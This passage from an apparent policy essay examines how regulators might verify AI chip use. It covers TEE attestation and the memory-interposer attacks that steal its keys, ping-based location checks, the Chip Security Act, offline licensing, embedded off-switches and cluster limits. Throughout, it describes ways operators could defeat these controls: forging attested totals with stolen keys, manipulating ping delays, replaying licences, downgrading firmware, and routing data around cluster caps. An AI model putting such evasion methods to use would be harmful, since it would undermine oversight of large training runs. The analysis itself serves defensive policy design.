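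The checker from the previous section, which signs a job's total inside a TEE, would fail in the same way. A developer with a stolen attestation key could make a signing key on an ordinary computer, certify it as the checker's, and sign any total the law allows. All the signatures would be valid, and the regulator would have no reason to look further.

Designs for more detailed checks often inherit this weakness. *PAL*M* (2026), for example, proposes attesting to properties of large AI models with Intel TDX and an Nvidia H100. It assumes an attacker who controls the host machine's software, but excludes attacks that use memory interposers or physically swapped GPUs, either of which an operator under a restriction could attempt.

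### The makers' reply

Intel (2025) responded to the first two attacks by noting that its 2021 paper had already put them outside the technology's scope. Intel declined to issue a CVE, the standard public record of a security flaw. Its notice about the third attack, *TEE.fail* (2025), confirms that the method extends to its 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors, but does not change the company's position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD doesn't plan a fix either. The primer *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) argues that the attacks "confirm rather than refute" the decision to exclude physical attacks.

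The security expert Schneier (2025) disagrees, writing in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". The makers have the stronger case on their technical documents, which clearly stated the limits years earlier. But Schneier has a point about how companies sell the technology. ANSSI observes that providers often present it as a way to run remote jobs as securely as on one's own premises, which would require resistance to physical attacks.

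The makers' position is reasonable for an ordinary cloud customer. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) argues that a cloud company would lose far more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain by physically attacking its own servers. This deterrent works because the victims are customers, who can take their business elsewhere.

A regulator can't rely on the cloud company to guard the evidence when the company and its customer want to break a rule together, or are the same company, because the cloud company would then be a suspect.

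### What ANSSI would rely on it for

The French agency ANSSI published its position about four weeks before TEE.fail. It recommends that customers turn on confidential virtual machines wherever they are available, as one layer of defence among several. These machines make it harder for another customer on the same server to steal data through a side channel, and for an administrator to simply read the memory. But ANSSI says the technology is not secure enough against targeted, active attacks by a hostile administrator, and cannot secure an entire system on its own.

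Physical attacks are only part of the reason. ANSSI points out that researchers have regularly got around these protections over the past ten years, and that no profile exists for certifying them under Common Criteria, the international standard for security evaluations. It also found that customers of current cloud services cannot check all the software that starts a confidential virtual machine, because the cloud company supplies some of it, so an administrator might be able to insert altered code without touching the hardware.

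Confidential computing can protect the hospital from other customers and curious staff, even if the regulator gives its attestations little weight. This suggests using it for that protection and relying on another mechanism to enforce the compute restriction.

### Better memory

One possible defence is to keep sensitive data inside the chip package. AI GPUs already do this with most of their data. Their high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits in the same package as the processor, so there is no memory slot for an interposer. Semiconductor Engineering's *Confidential Computing To Secure AI Workloads* says that directly probing HBM is impractical, and recommends keeping the most critical keys in memory on the processor die itself. If Intel had kept its attestation keys there, an interposer could not have read them, though it could still have exposed patient records in main memory.

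The GPU's protection depends heavily on the package, because the data inside may not be encrypted. According to *CloakLM* (2026), Hopper and Blackwell GPUs control access to their HBM but store model weights there unencrypted, because encrypting every access would be too slow. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) says instead that Blackwell's B100 encrypts its HBM, but its researchers could not test this because no cloud offered the chip in confidential mode at the time. *CloakLM* is more recent and fits Nvidia's account better. If *CloakLM* is right, anyone who found a practical way to probe HBM could read the weights directly.

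Customers, too, can attack hardware, and they don't need physical access to do it. *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier, 2026) describes two attacks reported that year, GDDRHammer and GeForge, which use software to cause errors in a graphics card's memory. On a consumer card, researchers used GeForge to take full control of the host computer, and they said that both attacks could do the same on a workstation card. Neither card is a data-centre chip with HBM, so the result doesn't show that an H100 is vulnerable.

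CPU makers could also restore integrity protection. Intel recommends an optional mode, available on its 5th-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors, against attacks like Battering RAM. It attaches a check value to the data in memory. The value is 29 bits long, according to an Intel white paper, so a random change would go unnoticed about once in 537 million attempts. However, the check does not prevent the repeated ciphertext that WireTap and TEE.fail exploit. It also cannot detect when an attacker restores an old value together with its old check value.

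A full solution would need encryption that changes with every write and protection against replay, both fast enough for large servers. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot update existing processors to do this. In September 2026, Sakurai still considered it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

### Revoking keys, and giving each chip its own

When a key leaks, the maker can revoke it so verifiers stop accepting its signatures. *SGX.fail* credits SGX with unusually good procedures for recovering from a compromise, including updates to the processor's internal code. These procedures work well when an update can repair the flaw, because the maker can then stop trusting machines that haven't installed it. They are much less useful here, since every affected server has the same weakness and no update removes it. The maker would have to revoke keys one at a time, after learning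 that each had been stolen, and it couldn't rely on the machine's owner to report the theft because the owner is the attacker.

Giving every chip a separate key limits the damage from a stolen key if the regulator keeps a register like the one in the first section. Intel's reports make this possible because its certificates tie each attestation key to one server. By contrast, all the validating machines on the blockchain network Secret shared one master key, so Chuang and colleagues could obtain it after extracting a private key from a single machine's TEE.

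Separate keys are less of an obstacle to an operator who owns all the machines. To hide a training run on 5,000 GPUs, the cloud company might need the keys of 625 servers. A news report that Schneier quotes describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack. At that rate, 625 servers would take about 31 hours. Even if the attack takes ten times as long, a company planning a two-month run could accept the delay.

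The GPU's key is better protected than the CPU's was. Nvidia says its Blackwell GPUs never expose their signing keys to software, firmware or the host. A regulator could therefore trust a report from the GPU, such as the signed daily total suggested in the previous section, more than a total calculated by software on the CPU, provided the GPU did the counting itself.

### Guarded buildings, and proof that a machine is in one

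All three attacks require physical access to the server's memory, so guards, locks and cameras are an effective defence if the people in charge of them are honest. Since 2025, much of the effort has gone into proving that a machine belongs to an organisation with a building secured this way. Chuang and colleagues say that several services built on TEEs, mostly blockchain services, are adopting such checks.

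| Method | Who vouches for the machine | How |
|---|---|---|
| AMD VLEK | A cloud company registered with AMD | A special signing key for that company's machines |
| Intel POE | The machine's owner | A signed statement that names the machine |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation | A certificate for the processor's unique number |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud company | A second security chip or its virtual equivalent, with a certificate from the company |
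| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several independent organisations | A shared register, with evidence such as visits by witnesses |

The first two methods work only with one maker's processors. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) sets out a standard format for Intel's ownership statements. Sakurai's TEE Anchor works across Intel, AMD and Arm designs and adds about five milliseconds to a check. Rezabek and colleagues' Data Center Execution Assurance takes several hundred milliseconds but ties the job to a particular physical machine through two separate sources of trust.

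These methods would help the hospital against a criminal who ran a fake cloud service from a garage, using a genuine processor and an interposer, because the service's reports would lack the cloud company's endorsement. But if a regulator suspected the cloud company itself, most of these methods would offer only the company's own assurance. Rezabek and colleagues treat the data centre as a "disinterested, mutually trusted third party", and Sakurai excludes attackers who can physically reach the organisation's machines.

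The Proof of Cloud Alliance comes closer to what a regulator needs, because outsiders take part in the checks and a majority must approve each new entry. A regulator could also issue TEE Anchor certificates itself after inspecting each server. The certificate would show which machine the inspector saw, but not whether the operator later moved or opened it.

### From the cautious company to the open attacker

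Confidential computing is still useful against a minimally adversarial operator. A cost of a thousand dollars won't stop any company that can afford AI chips, but tampering with servers means asking employees to take part in something plainly illegal, and any of them might talk. With attestation, a listed company tempted to round down its reported usage would have to commit deliberate fraud rather than make a convenient mistake, and it may well decide against it.

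A covert attacker will accept that risk if the chance of detection is small enough. Random inspection caught large-scale tampering in the first section's example because the chips showed signs of it. If the operator removes the interposer without a trace, an inspector who later opens 20 servers, or all of them, will find nothing. Attestation can deter this attacker only if something else makes the intrusion visible, such as a seal that covers the CPU and its memory as well as the GPU. A seal on the GPU alone would not reveal an intrusion by the route TEE.fail used.

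An attacker acting openly can leave the interposers in place and ignore inspectors. Revoking the attacker's keys would stop other people from trusting its reports, but would not by itself stop the chips from working. Any remaining protection has to come from the AI chip, whose key the 2025 attacks did not reach. A well-equipped laboratory might still defeat that protection. ANSSI notes that hardware attacks have exposed attestation keys before, citing 2021 work in which researchers induced faults in AMD processors.

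## Can a chip's location be checked without exposing its work?

Smugglers get around the US export controls on advanced AI chips. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators that computers containing Nvidia chips are reaching China this way. An ordinary attestation doesn't show where a chip is, but if the verifier also times the reply, the chip's signing key can help to set an upper limit on its distance from the verifier. This requires much less information from the chip than checking its workload does.

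### How a ping limits distance

The usual method is based on the ping, a short network message that calls for a reply. A landmark, which is a server at a known location, sends the chip a fresh random number and times how long the chip takes to return a signature on it. The server then checks that the signature came from that particular chip. Since nobody can predict the number, the chip cannot prepare its reply early.

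No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km per millisecond in empty space and about 200 km in optical fibre. *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location*, an online essay about a proposal from CNAS, uses both figures. If the reply arrives after *t* milliseconds and signals travel at *v* kilometres per millisecond, the distance *d* between the server and the chip must satisfy

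*d* ≤ *v* × *t* / 2.

A round trip of 10 milliseconds leaves at most 5 milliseconds each way, so at the speed of light in fibre the chip is within about 1,000 km. The true distance is usually much shorter, because cables take detours, network equipment adds delays and the chip needs time to sign.

The 1,000 km limit holds only if the signal travelled entirely through ordinary fibre. Radio links carry signals at almost the full speed of light, so a verifier who faces a rich attacker should assume that speed, which raises the limit to 1,500 km. This makes the test harder for honest owners to pass. If the nearest forbidden border is 1,500 km from the landmark, only a reply within 10 milliseconds rules out a chip on the far side. An honest chip on perfectly straight fibre could be 1,000 km away and still pass, but if detours and signing add 4 milliseconds, it has to be within 600 km. If the border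 is only 100 km from the landmark, the reply has to arrive within two thirds of a millisecond. Regulators therefore need landmarks near the data centres they want to check, especially those close to a border. With several landmarks, each reply places the chip within a circle around that landmark, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap.

Slow signing also makes the location estimate less precise, because at fibre speed each millisecond the chip spends signing adds 100 km to the circle's radius. The verifier could subtract the normal signing time, but this is safe only if an attacker cannot sign faster.

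### Why a slow reply proves nothing

A short delay proves that a chip is near the landmark, but a long one doesn't prove that it is far away, because anybody can hold back a reply. A 100-millisecond round trip could come from a chip 10,000 km away or from one next door with a slow connection.

A regulator therefore can't use timing to prove that a chip is in China. It can only rule China out, by requiring the owner to show that the chip is close enough to a landmark in, say, Malaysia that it can't be in China. This puts the burden of proof on the owner and makes failures hard to interpret. A chip that doesn't answer in time might be in China, or it might be broken, switched off, or behind a congested connection.

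Older ways of locating computers on the internet are easier to fool because they convert delays into a most likely position instead of a maximum distance. An attacker can shift that position by adding delay. According to *Secure Client and Server Geolocation Over the Internet* (2019), attackers can also make delays look shorter, since standard pings do not protect the timing from tampering. By doing both, they can forge a location to within a few tens of kilometres of their chosen place. Requiring a signed reply to a random number stops attackers from making delays look shorter. If the verifier calculates only a maximum distance, adding delay just enlarges the area where the chip could be.

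The satellite system GPS is more precise than delay-based checks, but someone who controls a chip's surroundings can feed the chip false signals. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), concludes that delay-based checks are much harder to falsify than GPS and precise enough to help enforce export controls.

### What the landmark learns about the chip

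The exchange shows which chip answered, roughly where it is, and when it was online. The chip receives only a random number from the server and returns only a signature on it. The calculation doesn't use patient records, model weights or even the type of job, so the hospital from the first section could let its chips answer pings all day without revealing anything about a patient.

The timing of a chip's replies could reveal a little about the customer's work if the chip answered more slowly when it was busy. The chip's designers can avoid this by having the replies signed by a separate security processor that the customer's job doesn't use.

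The operator has more to lose than its customers, because a complete set of answers shows where all its chips are. A competitor could use this information to work out the size and timing of a new data centre, and a hostile state could use it to choose targets. Landmarks should therefore sign their challenges too, so that strangers can't locate chips by sending their own. The same information makes the scheme useful, since regulators need to know where each chip is supposed to be. IAPS recommends pairing delay-based checks with a central register of chips.

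Location checks could also benefit honest owners. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a government worried about smuggling through third countries might extend its export controls to them. If customers there could cheaply prove that they still had their chips, chip makers might be able to keep selling to them.

### A data centre cut off from the internet

Some operators keep their most sensitive machines off the internet so that remote attackers cannot reach them and stolen data cannot get out. Such a data centre would have to give up part of this protection to answer pings. A one-way data link, which some secure sites use, would not work because the challenge has to come in and the signature has to go out. Inspecting each message carefully is also difficult, because it takes time and every extra millisecond widens the circle in which the chip could be.

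The outgoing traffic would be small. If 10,000 chips each sent a 100-byte reply every hour, the total would be 24 megabytes a day. If an attacker filled every reply with stolen data, leaking a 400-gigabyte model would take about 46 years, but a hospital's most sensitive records could leak within a day. The incoming connection is probably the greater danger, because it gives attackers a route to machines that previously had none.

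An inspector could avoid the problem by bringing a landmark into the building and disconnecting it afterwards. But someone would have to travel there for every check, so the method would lose much of its cost advantage over counting the chips by hand. A portable landmark may still be the sensible choice for a few isolated sites.

### Keys, servers and repetition

The method depends on a signing key that the chip's owner cannot copy. With a copy, the owner could put an ordinary computer next to a landmark in Malaysia and have it answer on time, while the chip was used in China. Forwarding the challenge to the distant chip wouldn't work, because the detour would delay the answer. The 2025 attacks on server CPUs showed that some attestation keys are cheap to steal, though none of those attacks extracted a key from a GPU.

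Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying a GPU by a fingerprint of its hardware instead of a stored key. Their prototype re-identified GPUs with up to 100 per cent accuracy in small tests. That is encouraging, but a regulator would have to tell apart a very large number of chips as they aged and ran at different temperatures. It would also need to know that nobody could imitate a fingerprint with other equipment.

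Whoever runs the landmarks also has to be honest. A company that ran its own landmark could claim that a reply had taken 2 milliseconds when it took 80, or could secretly move the landmark along with the chips. A biased verifier could accuse an innocent company by falsely reporting that its chips never replied. If several independent organisations run landmarks, the company can at least cite another landmark's record in its defence.

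The verifier needs more than one measurement because network traffic can delay an honest reply. Delays only make the chip look further away, so the verifier can send many pings and keep the fastest reply. If each ping has a one in ten chance of avoiding congestion, the chance that all 50 pings in a series meet congestion is about half a per cent. The verifier also has to repeat the series regularly, since somebody could move the chip soon after it passes. How often depends on how long a smuggled chip may work unnoticed, which weekly checks, for example, would limit to a week.

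### The CSET study

*Tracking AI Chips* (Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen, 2026), published in September by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares pings with other ways of locating chips. CSET judged each method on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability, and found pings and physical inspections the most feasible. It considers pings more robust than other geolocation techniques, inventory software, and inspections by post or video. Pings are also more cost-effective than physical inspections and scale better to larger numbers of chips.

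CSET recommends a central ping system, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. A single body would keep track of where each chip is meant to be, even after the chip has changed owners several times. That body could be the chip designers, trusted third parties, or the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls. To avoid conflicts of interest, a third party certified by BIS would run the landmarks and the servers that collect reports, which would also deal with the dishonest landmark described above.

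The study recommends that BIS first let each company choose its own method, rather than require pings immediately, so that the industry can test several. BIS could later require whichever worked best.

CSET concludes that governments could deploy location verification at a "feasible but non-trivial" cost. That is more cautious than the older IAPS paper, which called a software-only scheme relatively cheap and estimated that setting it up and running it for several years would cost under a million dollars. Landmarks are ordinary servers, so such a figure is plausible for the pings alone. Investigations could raise the cost, because every chip that fails to respond may require an inspector's visit.

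CSET expects location checks to generate leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, but it warns that their "significant shortcomings" limit their value and have received too little attention. One shortcoming is accuracy, which CSET puts at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). This is enough to identify a city, and so usually a country, but not to show that a chip is still in the building its owner declared. The imprecision does help protect the operator's privacy.

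A more serious weakness is probably that a failed check is ambiguous. A smuggler can disconnect a chip from the internet and use it offline, and the regulator will know only that it has stopped responding. That is a good lead if very few legitimately held chips stop responding, but if thousands do because of faults, repairs and resales, inspectors won't have time to investigate them all. By the time they visit, the smuggled chips may already be in a country that doesn't let inspectors in.

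### The Chip Security Act

The main US proposal to require location checks is the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, which would require exported advanced chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that helps verify whether anyone has illegally diverted them. The mechanism may be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. The Commerce Department would choose from roughly four options, including periodic on-site audits and pings, and could require just one. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the choices as facility inspections, company attestations and ping-based signals. The attestations seem to be companies' own declarations, not cryptographic signatures,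 so the weakest option might require little more than a promise from the company.

The March version would also require a report to BIS if there was evidence of tampering, or if a mechanism still failed, after a reasonable time for repairs, to confirm that a chip had stayed out of forbidden countries. It would allow but not require the Commerce Department to keep a register of every exported chip's location and user.

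Rehman, a blogger who disclaims legal expertise, has two main criticisms of the bill. The first is that it doesn't require its "periodic" audits to be unannounced, so a company could move incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrived. The inspection arithmetic in the first section also relied on surprise, since it assumed that the operator couldn't predict which chips an inspector would open. Rehman's second criticism is that the deadlines are too long. The basic mechanisms would become compulsory up to a year after enactment, instead of 180 days as first proposed, and any stronger ones might take about four years.

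In July 2026, lawmakers moved to add the Act and two other chip measures to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Beijing denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026). Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed them on 3 December (Political Wire, 2026). Faisal says that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed, and that the Act requires either location tracking or inventory monitoring.

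*US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that a senior House Republican released the full defence bill on 8 December and that the House could vote on it that week. The bill, which was not yet law, contains new requirements for businesses to track their chips. It would also make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips. Location checks can't detect this kind of access, because a chip in Malaysia passes them even when its user is in China.

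Industry and at least one of the Act's supporters disagree about whether companies can do what it requires. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America, Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the Act, told MIT Technology Review that November that Nvidia's representatives had said "yeah, of course we can do this" in technical discussions but never put it in writing. Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine's request for comment.

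Foster wants the bill to pass, and nobody else has confirmed the conversation, but CSET's independent assessment supports him on feasibility. The association's objection that the technology is "untested" is stronger, and CSET's proposed trial period is a reasonable answer to it. The two sides may also partly be discussing different systems, since the Act's weaker options are clearly feasible while a ping system that withstands a determined smuggler is much harder to build. Foster plans a stricter bill in 2027, under which advanced GPUs would need a licence to operate.

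### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already offers a tool that can report its chips' location. Nvidia presented the software in December 2025 as an optional service that customers would install themselves to monitor their GPUs. The company said that the software could only read data, not change how a GPU works, and that Nvidia's GPUs contained no tracking hardware or kill switches. The finished product, Fleet Intelligence, is free, and Nvidia publishes the source code of its agent, the program that runs on each machine and sends data to Nvidia's cloud.

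On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the previously optional Fleet Intelligence software for "neoclouds" outside the United States, meaning companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. The stated purpose is to let customers verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. Nvidia gave no start date. The software covered more than 100,000 GPUs at the time. O'Gara and colleagues give a similar number as an example of how many a leading developer uses to train its models.

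Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* lists what the agent gathers, which is far more than a location check needs.

| | Signed ping | Fleet Intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The chip's key | Serial numbers and identifiers for the GPU, machine and disks |
| Place | A maximum distance from each landmark | Public and private IP addresses |
| Time | When the chip answers | Regular readings and the time of the last restart |
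| Intensity of use | Nothing | Power, temperature, memory in use, activity of the arithmetic units |
| Links between chips | Nothing | Amount of NVLink traffic |
| Customers' data and model weights | Nothing | Nothing |

The agent doesn't collect the hospital's records or the developer's weights, but its readings could reveal something about their work. They show how busy the GPU's tensor cores are and which number formats these cores use. Tensor cores do most of a model's arithmetic. Nvidia says one reason to collect these figures is to analyse training and inference performance, and that energy readings can show which workloads or tenants use the most power. A developer who would accept a ping might reasonably object to sending all this to a chip maker and perhaps, through an audit, to a government.

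The location evidence is weaker than a well-designed ping would provide. The list includes no location or delay measurements, although Nvidia's servers could measure the delay themselves. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, citing Reuters, reports that the software estimates a chip's location from the delay to Nvidia's servers, about as accurately as an IP address would. This estimate may be open to the delay tricks described earlier, unless Nvidia combines it with a signed challenge and uses the delay only to set a maximum distance.

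Fleet Intelligence includes a daily attestation of each GPU, but this works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips and is meant for machines outside confidential mode. For an H100, the regulator would have to rely on a software agent that runs on the operator's computer and whose source code the operator can modify.

Nvidia originally described the data as "customer managed and customizable", which suggests that customers could withhold some of it. In November, it didn't specify whether neoclouds will keep that choice or could meet the requirement by sending only each chip's identity and location.

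## Can licences and cluster limits work without seeing the workload?

A location check can show that a chip is still in Malaysia, but it doesn't limit what anyone does with the chip. Offline licences limit how long a chip can run, and cluster limits cap how many chips can work together on one job. Neither requires reading a customer's code or data, so the hospital's records should be safe. But the regulator can't see the jobs either, which makes it difficult to stop an illegal training run without also stopping the hospital's work.

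### The licence, the meter and the throttle

O'Gara and colleagues divide offline licensing into three parts. The licence is a small digital file that sets how much the owner may use the chip. The meter counts that use. The throttle stops or slows the chip once the count reaches the licensed amount. The scheme is "offline" because the chip can do all this without an internet connection.

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, worked out a version simple enough to install on existing chips as a firmware update. Its meter counts clock cycles, the ticks of the signal that keeps a chip's circuits in step. A chip at 1.7 GHz ticks 1.7 billion times a second, and 30 days contain 2,592,000 seconds, so a 30-day licence would allow

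1.7 × 10⁹ × 2,592,000 ≈ 4.4 × 10¹⁵ cycles.

Petrie's own example of a licence, for 10¹⁵ cycles, would last the same chip just under a week.

When the chip starts, its firmware looks for a licence and makes three main checks.

| Attempted trick | What the chip checks |
|---|---|
| Writing a counterfeit licence | The regulator's signature |
| Using an old licence again | The serial number, which must be higher than that of any licence the chip has used before |
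| Copying a licence to another chip | The device identity in the licence, which must match the chip's own |

If the licence passes, the chip records the serial number, adds the allowance to its meter and works normally. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip halts until the owner supplies another licence. These checks don't rely on a secret inside the chip, so a stolen attestation key would not help anyone forge a licence.

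The record of used serial numbers is harder to protect. If the owner could restore an earlier copy of the chip's memory, the chip would accept an old licence again. Petrie suggests keeping the record in fuses, which can't be reset once the chip blows them, though perhaps only tens or hundreds are available. If each licence used up one fuse, 100 fuses would last about eight years with monthly licences but less than two years with weekly ones.

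In this design, a chip also loses the rest of its allowance when it loses power, so frequent restarts would use up licences faster. Confidential computing might make this worse, because the GPU resets before and after each protected job. The firmware would have to preserve the allowance through a reset without letting the operator restore what has already been used.

Owners could also try to install older firmware that has no licensing. To prevent this, the chip needs a counter that only goes up and sets the oldest firmware version the chip will run. Nvidia's product brief lists such a protection for the H100. Another risk is that owners could save up licences and keep using their chips long after the regulator stopped issuing new licences. Petrie proposes requiring a signed report that the chip has used its old licences before the regulator issues more. This check depends on the attestation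 key, so someone who stole the key could get around it.

Licensing suits a data centre without an internet connection better than pings do, because it doesn't depend on timing. The owner can email the regulator a list of device identities, then carry the licences into the building on a disk. If the regulator doesn't ask for reports on used licences, the chips never have to send anything out.

Petrie thought in 2024 that a chip maker could build a first version of the firmware in about three months and a more robust one in six. Two years later, Ansari still rated metering inside the chip as needing research and development. These judgements are compatible because Petrie's firmware only has to count cycles and does not claim to resist physical attacks, whereas Ansari was mostly assessing hardware that counts arithmetic operations and withstands tampering. The licence itself is familiar technology,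 since Intel already sells licences that unlock extra functions on its processors, under the name Intel On Demand.

### What a count of clock cycles reveals

Petrie chose clock cycles because they most closely measure how long a chip has been in use, and every AI chip can count them. Most chips also have several clocks, so the firmware could detect tampering by comparing the clocks.

The cycle count also reveals little about the workload. At a steady clock speed, a chip that analyses scans for a month uses as many cycles as one that trains a chatbot or sits idle. Many chips slow their clocks when idle, so the total may show roughly how active a chip was, but not what it was doing. The regulator mainly learns how often each chip needs a new licence. Longer licences would reveal even less, but a smuggled chip could then run longer before it stopped.

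The same discretion makes the number of licences a poor way to tell jobs apart. At the speed assumed in the first section, 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a 30-day licence covers about 10²¹ operations, so a developer would need about 9,600 licences to reach the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The regulator could therefore prevent illegal training by giving each company fewer licences than that.

To be certain, though, it would have to assume that every chip runs at top speed. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), a study from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists the H100's top speed as almost 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second. At that speed, the safe limit falls to about 1,950 licences. A company that used 2,000 chips for a month to answer customers' questions would exceed that limit without training anything.

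A regulator that relies on cycle counts therefore has to grant or refuse licences based on who the applicant is rather than what the chips do. It can refuse a smuggler, or a company whose chips were missing at the last inspection. It can ask applicants what they plan to do, but cycle counts won't show whether they told the truth. O'Gara and colleagues list more specific measurements, such as uses of the arithmetic units or traffic between chips. These would distinguish workloads better, but would also reveal more about each one.

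In an emergency, a control that can't distinguish between workloads may be enough. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) includes offline licensing in a proposed "pause button" for dangerous training runs. But if the regulator paused training by withholding all licences, the hospital's chips would stop too. To avoid this, the regulator would have to keep issuing licences to the hospital and trust it not to let a developer use its chips.

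### Thousands of small switches

A licence check in firmware happens in one place, so an attacker who physically bypasses it there unlocks the chip. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes spreading the check across thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, inside each new chip. Each block controls a simple part the chip needs to work, such as part of its addition circuits or a switch that routes data left or right.

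Each block starts with an allowance of zero. It generates a long random number, which the chip's owner sends to the licence issuer. The issuer signs the number and returns it. The block verifies the signature, increases its allowance and lets its part of the chip work until the allowance runs out. The number is new each time, so an old licence can't be reused. The issuer can therefore stop a chip by withholding new licences. This works even on a smuggled chip in a shielded room, which an "off" signal would never reach.

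Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, mostly for checking signatures. Ten thousand blocks would need at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5 per cent of the H100's 80 billion. The public key is part of the wiring, and the chip holds no private key that could be stolen.

The redundancy helps because an attacker has to disable the blocks without breaking the circuits they control. Suppose an attack works on each block 99.9 per cent of the time. If the attempts are independent and every block must be disabled, the chance of defeating all 10,000 is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 22,000. Editing circuits one at a time would also be slow, and Petrie notes that the features of advanced chips are smaller than the most common editing tools can resolve. The main adversary in the paper is a secret project with a billion dollars that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips, so it would have to succeed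 many times.

The calculation fails if an attacker can defeat every block at once, through a flaw in the shared design, a stolen licensing key or a route through the chip that avoids the blocks. Petrie proposes mixing several block designs in one chip, with different cryptography and in some cases none, and auditing the layout for unguarded routes. Another drawback, Ansari points out, is that the blocks are spread across the chip, so no single sealed boundary protects them. A guarantee processor, the sealed second processor that Petrie and colleagues propose, is easier to enclose but is a single point of failure.

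Honest users would probably notice licensing most after a power cut. Every block's allowance would reset to zero, and a data centre with 10,000 chips would need new licences for all of them before any could work. The paper recommends licences that last for days, so that chips keep working if they lose their connection to the issuer, but that doesn't help a chip that has lost its allowance. The hospital would need either a very fast issuer or a backup power supply.

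### How much can ten kilobytes leak?

Unlike the firmware version, the 2025 design requires the chip to send out data for every licence. Petrie puts the amount at about 10 kilobytes and acknowledges that sending it may worry operators of isolated data centres. If somebody corrupted the chip's design or its communication software, the messages could contain stolen data instead of random numbers. Reading the messages wouldn't expose the theft, because stolen data would look random too if it were encrypted.

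As with replies to pings, the size of the messages limits how much data can leak. A large model's weights might take up a terabyte, which would take more than 270,000 years to leak at one 10-kilobyte message a day. But an encryption key takes up only 32 bytes, so a single message could hold more than 300 keys, and one of them might unlock an encrypted copy of the weights stored elsewhere.

The limit also weakens as the system grows. If 10,000 chips each leaked a different part of the model, the full terabyte would leak in 27 years. A ten-kilobyte message has room for 128-bit random numbers from only about 600 blocks. With 10,000 blocks per chip, each message would be 160 kilobytes, and the whole building could leak the model in less than two years. Operators should therefore set a limit for the whole building as well as for each chip.

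One of Petrie's alternative blocks might solve most of this problem. It combines its own identity with a counter instead of generating a random number. Petrie suggests it because random number generators are hard to verify. A gateway at the edge of the data centre could also predict the contents of each request and drop any that differ, which would leave almost no room for hidden data. Each block would need about 2,000 one-time fuses, enough for daily licences over five years.

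### Limiting how many chips can connect

Unlike licences, cluster limits rely on the fact that the largest training runs need many chips that exchange data quickly. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe links of hundreds of gigabytes a second inside a machine and tens of gigabytes a second between machines in a data centre. The hospital's dozen chips could run at full speed under a limit that made a 5,000-chip cluster useless for training.

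O'Gara and colleagues describe two versions of a cluster limit. In a fixed set, the maker assembles a group of chips that can exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with anything outside. The chips test for changes, such as altered firmware or an extra chip, and shut down if they find any. With an adjustable cap, each chip has a cryptographic identity and checks other chips' identities before exchanging data with them. The regulator can raise or lower the number of chips allowed to connect.

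A cap has to limit the size of the whole group, not just the number of direct partners each chip has. Chips commonly combine results in a ring, where each passes data only to the next. A limit of two partners per chip would therefore still allow a ring of 5,000 chips.

Encryption can enforce a group limit. If chips encrypt everything they send each other, only chips with the right key can take part, so whoever hands out the keys decides the size of the cluster. The same encryption protects the developer's weights from anyone who taps the cables. This is one of the few cases where customers and regulators need the same hardware. Part of that hardware already exists, since Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs can encrypt their NVLink traffic.

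The existing encryption doesn't limit anything yet, because the customer's own software sets up the connections. A regulator would need firmware that accepts link keys only from an approved source, for groups of an approved size. The regulator would learn which chips are grouped together and how many there are, but nothing about the workload. A developer might still consider the size of its cluster a trade secret.

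The limit also has to cover every route out of the chip. O'Gara and colleagues warn that data could bypass the fast links and travel through the server's CPU instead. This detour would slow training, and the chip could add a delay to discourage it further. Cluster management software can already show how a data centre's chips are connected, but the researchers doubt it would stop an operator who wanted to cheat. Switches are harder to alter but can detect only the devices plugged into them.

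### Failed chips and smuggled updates

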